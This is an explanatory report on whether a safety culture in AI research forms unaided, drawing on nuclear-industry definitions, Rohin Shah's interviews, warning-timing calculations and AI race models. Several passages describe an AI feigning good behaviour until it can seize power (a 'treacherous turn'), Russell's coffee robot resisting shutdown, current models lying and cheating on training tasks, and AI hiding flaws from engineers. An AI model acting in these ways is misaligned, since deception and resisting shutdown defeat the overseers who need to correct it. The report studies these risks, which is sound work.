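# Whether a safety culture in AI research forms on its own, and when field norms are easiest to shape

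## What a safety culture is and what the two sides claim

A safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that make people put safety first in their daily decisions, even when that takes more time or money. The term comes from nuclear power. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed it, partly because audits, standards and laws achieve little when people treat them as formalities.

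People who want such a culture in AI disagree about how it will form. Some expect researchers to develop it on their own as systems grow stronger and fail visibly. Others think it will come too late, or be too weak, unless people work to build it while the field is young. The answer affects funding and career decisions. For example, a donor who expects researchers to develop the culture without help has less reason to fund training, conferences or advocacy now.

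### The nuclear definition

Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People used it for five years without agreeing on its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as "an overriding priority". The agency's 2016 requirements, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, keep nearly the same wording but no longer confine the definition to nuclear plants.

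"Overriding" sets a high standard, because an organisation shows that safety is its priority only when safety conflicts with another goal. A company that tests carefully when it has weeks to spare has given little evidence of that priority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines the culture as values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", and it lists those goals as production, schedule and cost.

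The other difficulty is that nobody can observe an attitude directly. The IAEA's advisers answered that attitudes have visible effects, and they wrote pages of questions to find them. Do staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available? Do co-workers think well of the person who fills in the logbook completely? Can anyone name a promotion that depended on a candidate's attitude to safety? When a safety problem delays the restart of a plant, do managers use the delay to show that safety comes first? The advisers expected every organisation to respond with "But this is what we do already", so they asked for specifics. They also warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

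The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including freedom to raise concerns without retaliation and a "questioning attitude", which its staff added late in the drafting to guard against complacency. The traits are not enforceable, because the Commission chose to issue a policy statement instead of a regulation. It also left organisations to monitor their own values. Although the Commission has the power to license reactors, it only encouraged a safety culture and kept its power to compel for conduct.

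### What it would mean in AI

People who study AI governance often borrow ideas from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who look to nuclear regulation, and to aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, for lessons on risk management, incident reporting and safety culture inside organisations. Four habits carry over most directly to AI.

One habit of a safety culture is reporting failures. A researcher who finds that a model misbehaved, or that her own test was faulty, tells the people who need to know and does not suffer for it. The IAEA's advisers wanted managers to learn from errors and to avoid punishing people in ways that lead them to hide their mistakes. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts on AI risk judged 27 possible measures and rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security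 information the most effective, with 70 to 91 per cent agreement depending on the kind of risk.

In that survey, 70 to 86 per cent of experts also backed risk assessment before deployment, and 62 to 87 per cent backed outside audits at that stage. These figures record what experts believe would work, not whether the measures have prevented accidents.

Accepting delay means that a team holds back a model because a safety question is still open, and its managers defend the lost weeks. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list "permanent and relentless rush work" among the preconditions of disaster they find throughout information technology. They also want safety work to have more status, with senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", meaning incorrigible critics. In a research field,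 status would also mean publications, prizes and jobs.

Outsiders who try to grade these habits face the problem that the IAEA's advisers foresaw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents in which AI companies describe how they manage severe risks. It gives one company 75 per cent for a strong risk culture based only on a statement in its framework about building awareness of risk into daily work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a harder test, under which auditors would check whether a company's people look for hidden weaknesses before an incident exposes them.

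AI researchers also lack the agreement nuclear engineers had about what an accident is. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of danger from hypothetical future systems and want to focus on the harms of systems already in use. Other researchers worry most about future systems that people could no longer oversee. The field could form strong safety habits for one of these dangers and hardly any for the other.

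### Researchers and companies

Two groups could form a safety culture in AI, and either might do so without the other. One is the research community, which includes the people who publish, whether at universities or companies, and the conferences and journals that decide what counts as good work. The other is the companies, chiefly the few that build the largest systems and choose when to release them. Many people belong to both. The IAEA's advisers made a similar distinction for nuclear power. They gave plant operators the main responsibility because human performance affects safety most directly at the plants. Research organisations had to state the limits of their results, watch for misuse of their work, and pass on findings that might invalidate an earlier safety analysis.

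The tools differ as well. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, runs a programme called *Safety Critical AI*. In 2021 the programme published six recommendations on anticipating harm when publishing AI research. A year later it met with conference organisers to examine how well ethics review, such as statements of a paper's likely impact, was working. Such rules shape what authors write but do not determine whether a company postpones a product.

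Researchers already disagreed in 2017 about whether norms would spread from one group to the other. For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about a proposed principle that AI developers should foster cooperation, trust and transparency. Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought the principle could work better in universities, where competitive advantage matters less. The philosopher Patrick Lin doubted that there was a single AI community, given how many professions it would include. Shahar Avin, who studies extreme risks, was more hopeful. He argued that skilled researchers were so scarce that they could make demands on their employers about openness and about which projects to take on. Spreading norms this way depends on skilled researchers remaining scarce.

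A norm can also lose some of its value when it moves from one setting to another. Openness is a virtue in a university, but a company that tests whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon would be reckless to publish every result.

### The two positions

People who expect a safety culture to form by itself argue that AI systems improve step by step, so a weaker system will fail in a limited way before a stronger one can fail disastrously. Researchers will notice the failure, find the cause and fix it, since a catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone. Each fix leaves behind a test or a habit, and over time these add up to a culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, put a rough 90 per cent on AI not causing human extinction in this way even without extra help. On this view, early campaigning has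 some use, but much of it promotes a culture that would have formed anyway.

Advocates of early action reply that people often see a danger and carry on anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known in advance, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting. Joshua Greene, a Harvard professor whom Conn interviewed, wanted the norms and institutions in place "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". Some advocates, such as Baum (2017) in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, put more emphasis on making researchers want safety than on imposing rules from outside. Adam Gleave, another doctoral student, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, recorded the same month as Shah's, that researchers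 were paying too little attention to safe and reliable systems, and that some technical problems could plausibly appear with little warning.

None of this settles the question. Shah's number is, by his own account, a guess, and Greene was stating a principle. The disasters are evidence that knowing about a hazard does not guarantee action, but studying disasters means selecting cases where warnings failed. There is seldom an inquiry when engineers heed a warning and fix the fault.

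### Three questions in one

Much of the quarrel comes from running three questions together:

1. Does a safety culture form at all if nobody makes a special effort?
2. Does it form before people need it?
3. Does effort spent early change the outcome more than the same effort spent later?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if everyone agrees that AI researchers will have sound habits within ten years, those habits will come too late if dangerous systems arrive in five. And even if no safety culture will form unaided, early effort may not be best, because early reformers may promote the wrong habits and people may listen more readily after something has gone wrong. Shah's views show this. By December 2025, when Wiblin recorded a new interview with him for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he led work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind.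 He still expected developers to see many problems in advance and deal with them, but he also thought catastrophe plausible enough to justify a significant effort against it.

The questions also require different evidence. The record of other industries is evidence about whether safety cultures form. Whether one forms in time also depends on how fast AI improves. Early and late effort are the hardest to compare, because nobody can try both on the same field from the same starting point.

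### Default path, counterfactual impact and leverage

The *default path* is what happens without the effort under discussion. For example, a new choir of twenty people rehearses once a week. Nobody mentions punctuality, people drift in, and every rehearsal starts ten minutes late. After 25 weeks the choir performs badly at a concert, the conductor loses patience, and everybody comes on time from then on.

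Now suppose one member spends an hour in the first week persuading the others to start on time, and the habit sticks. Her *counterfactual impact* is the difference between this and the default path. Twenty people each save ten minutes a week for 25 weeks, or about 83 hours in all. The years of punctual rehearsals after the concert don't count, because the choir would have had them anyway. They would all count if the choir would otherwise never have learned to start on time.

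*Leverage* is the lasting change that one unit of effort produces, here about 83 hours saved for one hour of effort. A member who waits until week 20 can save only about 17 hours, over the last five weeks. If the habit is harder to change by then and takes four hours of argument, her leverage is about four to one. Starting early has much higher leverage in this example, but in the first week nobody could be sure that lateness would be the problem. If the problem had turned out to be absences, the hour would have been spent on the wrong thing.

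### What "without intervention" leaves out

The meaning of a default path depends on which intervention it leaves out, and people in the AI debate often leave this vague. The interviewers asked Shah how likely things were to go well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". AI Impacts summarised this as no additional intervention from "current longtermists", meaning people who give great weight to the far future. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened it to no additional intervention at all. When a commenter compared the three versions, Shah said the one about longtermists fit best. He added that on another day he might have said 80 or 95 per cent, and that his estimate covered only AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

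The three wordings describe different situations. Without the longtermists, regulators, journalists, courts and worried employees still push companies towards caution. The shortest version, read literally, leaves developers with only their own incentives. Somebody could reasonably give 90 per cent to the first situation and far less to the second. The word "additional" also matters, because it leaves existing safety work in place.

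The nuclear definition makes the boundary harder to draw, because the IAEA's advisers treated the state as part of a safety culture. They put legislation at the top of their scheme, as the level that sets the national basis for that culture. A mild European counterpart is the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Union's AI law. The code gives examples of a healthy risk culture. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these include leaders who set the tone, incentives against excessive risk and internal reporting channels that people use. If a company opens such a channel because of the code, its culture formed through intervention, though not by longtermists. Insiders are also hard to classify. Shah came out of the AI safety movement and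 now works inside one of the largest developers, so his team belongs to the default path under some definitions and to the intervention under others.

The phrase "before advanced systems appear" also needs care, because part of that period is already over. In the December 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours and Shah took it as given that existing models sometimes lie and cheat on their training tasks, though Shah doubted that this amounted to the scheming people fear. The systems that first worried him, whose reasoning people could not follow or check, had not arrived, so he drew little comfort from how well current methods worked. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that the next stage may be close. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he expects much faster gains in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. Other specialists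 may dispute this forecast. But researchers can already apply habits such as reporting failures and testing before release to existing systems, and if Christiano is right, a culture fit for much stronger ones has perhaps a year or two to form.

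## The case that AI researchers will fix problems as they appear

People who expect AI researchers to fix problems as they appear rely on a chain of five claims:

1. AI systems become more capable gradually.
2. They fail in small ways before they can fail disastrously.
3. People notice the small failures and understand them.
4. Developers want to avoid a disaster.
5. Developers repair the cause of each failure as well as its symptoms.

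Rohin Shah gave a detailed version of this argument in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He presented several of its claims as a single point, but they are worth separating because each could be false even if the others are true.

### Gradual progress

Shah's optimism depended most on gradual progress. He imagined an AI system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four, with time to fix problems in each before the next. Progress could be fast, as long as there was no sudden jump. If the best AI went from below human level to far smarter than any person in a week, he guessed "70% of doom or something, maybe more". He trusted that number even less than his others because he could hardly picture such a world.

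The evidence for gradual progress is fairly good so far. Shah worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation, to combine benchmark scores since 2020 into one measure of capability. According to Wiblin's summary, progress still looked steady. Google DeepMind already relies on progress being gradual. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the company sets its danger thresholds with a safety margin, so that a test from a month ago can still cover a newer model.

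But a model's tendency to misbehave is separate from its capability. Shah thinks this tendency could change a lot between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. DeepMind therefore tests before every launch whether a model will, for example, incite violence or help somebody write a suicide note.

Progress could also be gradual and still leave too little time to fix problems. Shah expects an "intelligence explosion" at some point, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Capability would still rise smoothly with computing power and labour, but these inputs would grow so fast that people would have far less time between steps. He expects this to take years, not months, from the first automated researchers.

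### Small failures before large ones

Shah could hardly imagine AI causing human extinction without deceiving people, since they would otherwise switch it off. He would be very surprised if a system managed such deception when nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system trying it.

The usual objection is that a weak system might have reason to wait. If an AI wants power and can tell that it would lose a fight now, its best plan is to behave well until it can win. Writers on AI risk call this a "treacherous turn". By 2025 Shah accepted that safety methods have to keep working as AI becomes strong enough to take over, even if the AI knows where that point is. He still thought researchers could make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as supervising a system whose work people struggle to check. AI Impacts also interviewed Paul Christiano who, according to Shah's summary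 of the interviews in a newsletter, said that a treacherous turn that stopped short of catastrophe was the kind of evidence that could change his mind.

Some disasters might have no small version. Shah granted in 2019 that people could gradually hand the economy over to AI systems, because the systems did each job better, and end up with little say in it. Nothing would have visibly gone wrong at any stage.

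### Noticing the failure and understanding it

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, suggested that developers might see a failure and misread it. For example, an AI might hide information, and its developers might conclude that it had met a situation unlike its training data, then release a bigger model with the same fault. Shah thought it strange that nobody would investigate, but he admitted that he had no particular argument against this scenario.

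Shah expected AI to become easier to inspect. He argued that more capable systems would learn concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. Researchers might then find the part of a network that responds to deception and monitor it. A colleague objected that a perfectly honest AI would also need the concept of deception, so finding it would not show whether the AI intended to deceive anyone. Shah agreed, and said he was explaining why the task might be easier than people feared, not proposing that particular method.

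Improvements in AI capability may get researchers' attention more than failures do. DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk, including what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they all named some improvement in capability, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. This partly supports the optimists, because it means concern can grow without an accident. It offers less support for the claim about noticing failures, because a researcher impressed by GPT-4 may worry more about AI in general without having found anything wrong with a particular system. The survey also covered only one company, which had a team for the safety of advanced AI from early on.

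### Wanting to avoid disaster

Extinction would be as bad for AI developers as for everyone else, and Shah expected this to make them careful. He also doubted that a race between developers would make them reckless, since each would gain little by going slightly faster.

In the online discussion of the interview, a reader replied that developers would bear only part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Even China or India would suffer less than half of the deaths, and most of the loss would fall on future generations. Self-interest would therefore produce some caution, but much less than the danger deserved. Shah agreed and said this was why he worked on the problem. But he pointed out that developers can take less care than they morally should and still be unlikely to cause a disaster.

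Researchers also have to believe the danger is real. Shah wrote in his newsletter that he would worry more if the risk was real and people still disagreed about it when powerful systems arrived.

### Repairing causes or patching symptoms

Shah most expected the objection that developers would just block the particular behaviour that had embarrassed them, release the system again and hope for the best. He later called this a likely crux of his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers, and wrote that he didn't know why their intuitions differed from his. He guessed that they would point to neural architecture search, in which developers use large amounts of computing power to find a network design that works, often without knowing why it does.

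Shah gave fairness as an example. Someone noticed that AI systems were "not particularly fair", and researchers then studied fairness extensively. Developers kept the systems in use in the meantime, which Shah defended by arguing that the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

The example supports only part of his claim. It is good evidence that a visible fault can attract researchers without a campaign by people worried about extinction. But the growing number of papers does not show how many products became fairer. Continuing to use a system during repairs also makes sense only when people can tolerate the next failure. With a system that might do irreversible harm, developers would have to stop before studying the problem, and the fairness case contains no example of that.

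The colleague who had questioned Shah about deception thought people would probably notice it early but might be wrong about whether they had fixed it. He worried that only one person in charge of a big team had to make that mistake. Shah replied that such a person answers to shareholders, governments, the public and the rest of the team, and that human societies are generally cautious. Shah did not think this ruled the scenario out. They disagreed about how likely it was, but "maybe not by that much", he said.

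Shah's account of his own company, DeepMind, in 2025 gives the pessimists a better argument than neural architecture search does. When a safety problem appears in a released model, DeepMind can quickly adjust filters outside the model that catch particular requests. Changing the model itself is much harder, because fixing one thing can break another. Shah said filters cannot solve every problem, but they are the quickest response, so a company in a hurry will tend to treat the symptom first. It may fix the cause in the next version if nothing more urgent has come up.

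### What the 90 per cent covered

Shah put his estimate at "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", adding that 90 felt far too confident for somebody who couldn't predict the future. AI Impacts described the 90 per cent figure as "extremely rough" and as his view before taking other researchers' opinions into account.

The figure covered only extinction caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, not people using AI as a weapon or futures that are terrible but leave humans alive. For the default path, Shah imagined that the AI safety field vanished but its existing work remained, as did every conscientious researcher whom the field had not influenced.

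Readers of Bergal's short post about the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, disputed its description of the figure as "unusually large" as well as its loose wording. One objected that she had given no evidence of what other safety researchers believed, and that 10 per cent was plenty to bring somebody into the field. He worried that people would adopt pessimistic views because they thought all the experts held them. Someone else defended her wording, but only as an impression from private conversations, mostly around San Francisco.

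In the same discussion, Shah gave figures that matter more for the value of early work. He supposed that longtermists could halve the risk, from 10 per cent to 5, and guessed that a surprisingly large effort might reduce it to 3 or 4. Then he remembered how pessimistic he was about sudden jumps, and thought he should perhaps add five points to the 10 per cent and four to the 5, which makes about 15 per cent without the longtermists and 9 with them. He called the 5 per cent "very made up", even more so than the 10, and the 10 rose by half within one comment thread, so these figures are weak evidence. Still, even on an optimist's figures, safety work removes five or six percentage points of extinction risk. Christiano similarly thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5.

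If safety depended on all five claims, each would need a probability of about 98 per cent, given the ones before it, for all five to have a 90 per cent chance of being true. Few of the arguments above justify that much confidence. But disaster could be avoided even if some of the claims are false. Christiano spoke of several "saving throws", any one of which would be enough: there may be no serious problem, a little effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build the dangerous systems. Much of Shah's optimism likewise came from doubting the arguments for danger.

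### Shah's views in 2023 and 2025

By 2023 Shah was working at DeepMind and described the question as more open. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that nobody had a very compelling argument that AI would be either dangerous or safe by default. He also described a failure that had not come up in the earlier interview, in which a company could build a powerful system using a worse safety method than the experts would have recommended because it hadn't asked the right people. Finding a fix would then not be enough, because somebody would still have to get it to the team that needed it.

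In December 2025 Shah told 80,000 Hours that he still knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophe happens by default. He thought developers could easily make the mistake of rewarding an AI for deceiving them. But they train AI on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he would expect it to learn to cheat for a good score within that time. Taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. He conceded that no argument ruled out short-term deception growing into something more ambitious. His reasoning would also be weaker if developers began to train AI on much longer tasks.

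Shah was less flattering about the companies. He thought it more accurate to model them as "apathetic" than as adversaries, which is how outsiders who worry about AI often treat them. He meant that a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, not that it doesn't care. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speaking many languages to running quickly, and a change made for safety can damage any of the others. He advised outsiders who want a safety change to spell out exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else. His own team can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule it.

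This weakens the claim that developers will fix what they find. They may want to avoid disaster and know about a fault, but still leave it for months because other work comes first. In the nuclear industry's definition of a safety culture, safety is an overriding priority. A company that makes a few safety changes when it can fit them in has not met that standard.

Shah also expected governance to fall behind before technical work did. If AI speeds up AI research, it should speed up most safety research too, since the two involve similar tasks and a company can use the same systems for both. Writing and enforcing rules takes different skills, which AI systems may lack, and officials may not want to use AI for this work even if it is capable. Wiblin pointed out that some non-profits already planned to use AI this way. Shah agreed, but said they were a small part of governance. If he had to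 change careers, speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices. This fits his general preference for outside experts who keep checking what companies do, over fixed commitments that may go out of date.

### Is AI like other engineering?

Another argument for optimism is that engineers build a technology in steps, test it and fix what goes wrong, and on the whole this has worked. This argument needs no theory of AI. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses the robot uprising as a myth and notes that people are living longer and dying less often in accidents. He expects pessimists to reply by comparing humanity to a man who falls off a roof and says "So far so good" as he passes each floor.

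The pessimists Pinker mocks are partly right. The fall in accidental deaths is evidence that people learn from failure. But all of that evidence comes from failures that left survivors to learn from them, so we can't infer from it how people would cope with a technology whose first serious failure killed everyone.

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years, put the optimistic view bluntly in a debate with his fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio. "If it's dangerous, we won't build it," he said, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. This works only if developers recognise the danger before they build the system and all of them hold back.

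In 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, challenged LeCun in a Facebook discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It needs no hatred, wish for power or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully", he wrote in an excerpt reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur. He called this a simple mathematical observation. LeCun was not persuaded and expected obvious safeguards to be enough.

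Russell argues that an AI with the wrong goal, unlike a bridge with a cracked bolt, might have reason to hide the flaw and stop engineers from fixing it. If it did, the ordinary cycle of testing and fixing would break down just when people needed it.

How far this applies depends on whether real AI systems resemble the coffee robot, which pursues a single goal as effectively as possible. In 2019, Shah doubted that they would. He thought training produces a jumble of habits that tended to earn reward, and that a system like that might be easier to correct, much as people can be talked into new goals. He said this made him less confident in the arguments for danger but didn't give him an argument for safety.

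### Whether a warning comes early enough

Even if developers fix the causes of failures, they may start too late. The likelihood of this depends on how often warnings come and how long reform takes. The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

A *warning incident* is a visible failure that does limited harm and shows that a worse one is possible. Suppose that such incidents arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Reform takes d years once a warning has come, and T years remain before an AI system could cause a disaster. For reform to finish in time, the first warning has to arrive within the next T − d years. The chance that none does is exp(−λ(T − d)), so the chance of a warning early enough is

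1 − exp(−λ(T − d)).

If T is no longer than d, the chance is zero.

Suppose warnings come every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and reform takes two years. With five years left, a warning must arrive within three years for reform to finish in time, and the chance of that is 78 per cent. With three years left, it must arrive within one year, and the chance is 39 per cent.

In the three-year case, cutting the time reform takes from two years to one raises the chance from 39 to 63 per cent, and so does doubling the rate of warnings. Better reporting would provide more warnings without more accidents, because people could learn from more of the failures that already happen. Reform can also go faster if people prepare for it, for example by agreeing in advance what a company must do after a certain kind of failure. So some early work is useful even if most developers won't change anything until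 a failure alarms them.

If patching means that only half of all warnings lead to a real repair, the rate of useful warnings falls to 0.25 a year, and the chances worsen to 53 per cent with five years left and 22 per cent with three.

The formula treats warnings as equally likely in every year, although they probably become more frequent as more people use stronger systems. It also assumes that the first warning is still to come. If the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests count as warnings, the remaining question is whether reform can be finished before dangerous systems arrive. A company can change a filter quickly, but retraining a model takes longer and a law may take years. If a law takes two years and dangerous systems are eighteen months away, further warnings won't get it passed in time.

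## How competition can keep safety effort too low

A timely warning helps only if developers then put enough effort into fixing the problem, and competition can keep that effort low even when every developer wants safe systems. Part of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Caution also takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. And companies can't easily see how careful their rivals are, so each may cut corners because it expects the others to do so.

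### Why a company that wants safety buys too little of it

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and governments regulate. Even a company that cares only about profit will therefore spend money on safety until an extra dollar brings in less than a dollar of benefit. But these pressures seem weaker in AI, because customers can't inspect a complex neural network for faults and even experts struggle to explain its decisions.

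Harm to outsiders weakens the incentive further. Faulty brakes, for example, endanger pedestrians as well as the people who chose the car. Economists call such harm an externality, and companies do too little to prevent it because they don't pay its full cost. Askell and colleagues apply this to facial recognition. A company may not want its system used to suppress political speech, but safeguards cost money that it may never recover without liability or regulation. Microsoft responded by asking for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards.

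How much a company loses by delaying depends on the reward for being first. An early leader can tie customers to its product and hire scarce researchers. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer, and Askell and colleagues admit that these advantages are often greater. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to deploy too early, to win the first-mover's advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's deployment.

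Faster development also reduces how much researchers learn about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if development goes twice as fast. Each generation of AI then stays in use for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half the time to use it for safety work. They therefore know less about safety at each level of capability than they would have at the slower pace.

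### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

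Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

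s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, and it accepts a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, against 0.1 for staying behind. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. The follower would have to drop to 0.8 to win, and it already values the leader's success at 0.8, so it would gain nothing by doing so. The two cases differ only in how much each team minds losing.

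### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the gap will be. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
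| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column of the table. Adding teams does not raise the risk in one case the table omits, where capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

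Surprisingly, the risk was lowest when teams didn't know how capable they or their rivals were. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. Taken literally, this result supports keeping progress secret.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that advice. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points to research in which a developer that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up and so lower the risk. The conclusions change more when developers can respond to each other. In the 2013 model each team chooses once, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, so each can slow down on the understanding that the other will too. Secrecy makes this restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress until release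 can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and so is more tempted to break the understanding. Companies that release one model after another are closer to this situation than to a single race.

### When cooperation pays

Companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make this more likely, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates them:

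- Companies trust each other to be careful, for example because they publish how much they spend on safety.
- They share a large gain from mutual caution, such as fewer failures and less misuse.
- A careful company loses little if another cheats. When the European Union restricted lead in electronics, a manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from one that didn't, because the cheat couldn't sell there.
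- Cheating brings little advantage. A company that ignores the standard for USB connectors ends up with a product that fits hardly anything.
- Everyone suffers if nobody is careful, perhaps because one accident destroys public trust in the whole industry.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions combine. Two companies each gain 10 if both are careful and nothing if neither is. If only one is careful, it loses 4 and the careless one gains 8. Let p be the chance that the other company is careful. A company can then expect 10p − 4(1 − p) from being careful and 8p from being careless, so being careful is better if p is above two-thirds. If the lone careful company loses only 1 instead of 4, the threshold falls to one-third. It also falls to one-third if, instead, each company loses 3 when both are careless. But if the lone careless company gains 12, being careless is better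 even for a company that is certain the other will be careful.

A race for a very large prize may resemble that last case. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies as AI goes from automating programming for AI research to surpassing human scientists. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they devote to making AI more capable would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the limit, the others partly slow down and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model the race continues as before.

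These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that companies really race this hard. With a starting risk of 75 per cent, the contest for commercial leadership explains, on average, about two-thirds of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, it explains less than half. Most of the rest arises because each company ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

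*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a more hopeful result about the race to build AGI, or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper finds that a company that convincingly commits to caution should cause its rivals to slow down too. Making such a commitment convincing is hard, because a company can revise a voluntary commitment once it becomes expensive.

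### Shah's reply: the winner dies too

Shah doubted that a race would make developers reckless, partly because they would fear extinction themselves. He told AI Impacts that this sets AI apart from nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to hurt the other. Even if the United States and China each believed that the first to build advanced AI would win everything, he expected this fear to make them considerably more careful. He also thought the race had no finish line, because capabilities keep improving, with one side somewhat ahead and power shifting gradually between them.

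The 2013 model already accounts for the point about extinction, because it gives the winner nothing in a disaster. The leader in the worked example still accepts a 75 per cent risk of losing everything, because caution would let a rival it dislikes win. The objection that the race has no finishing line is stronger. If the leader would lose little by coming second, enmity is low and it can choose full safety. Safety effort therefore depends a lot on how much companies and governments think they would lose by coming second.

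Askell and colleagues reply that companies still benefit from staying ahead in a race without an end, particularly when the gap is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues raise a more serious problem. In their model, when the number of companies passes a certain threshold, all of them keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Fear of extinction leads a company to hold back only if doing so would noticeably reduce the danger.

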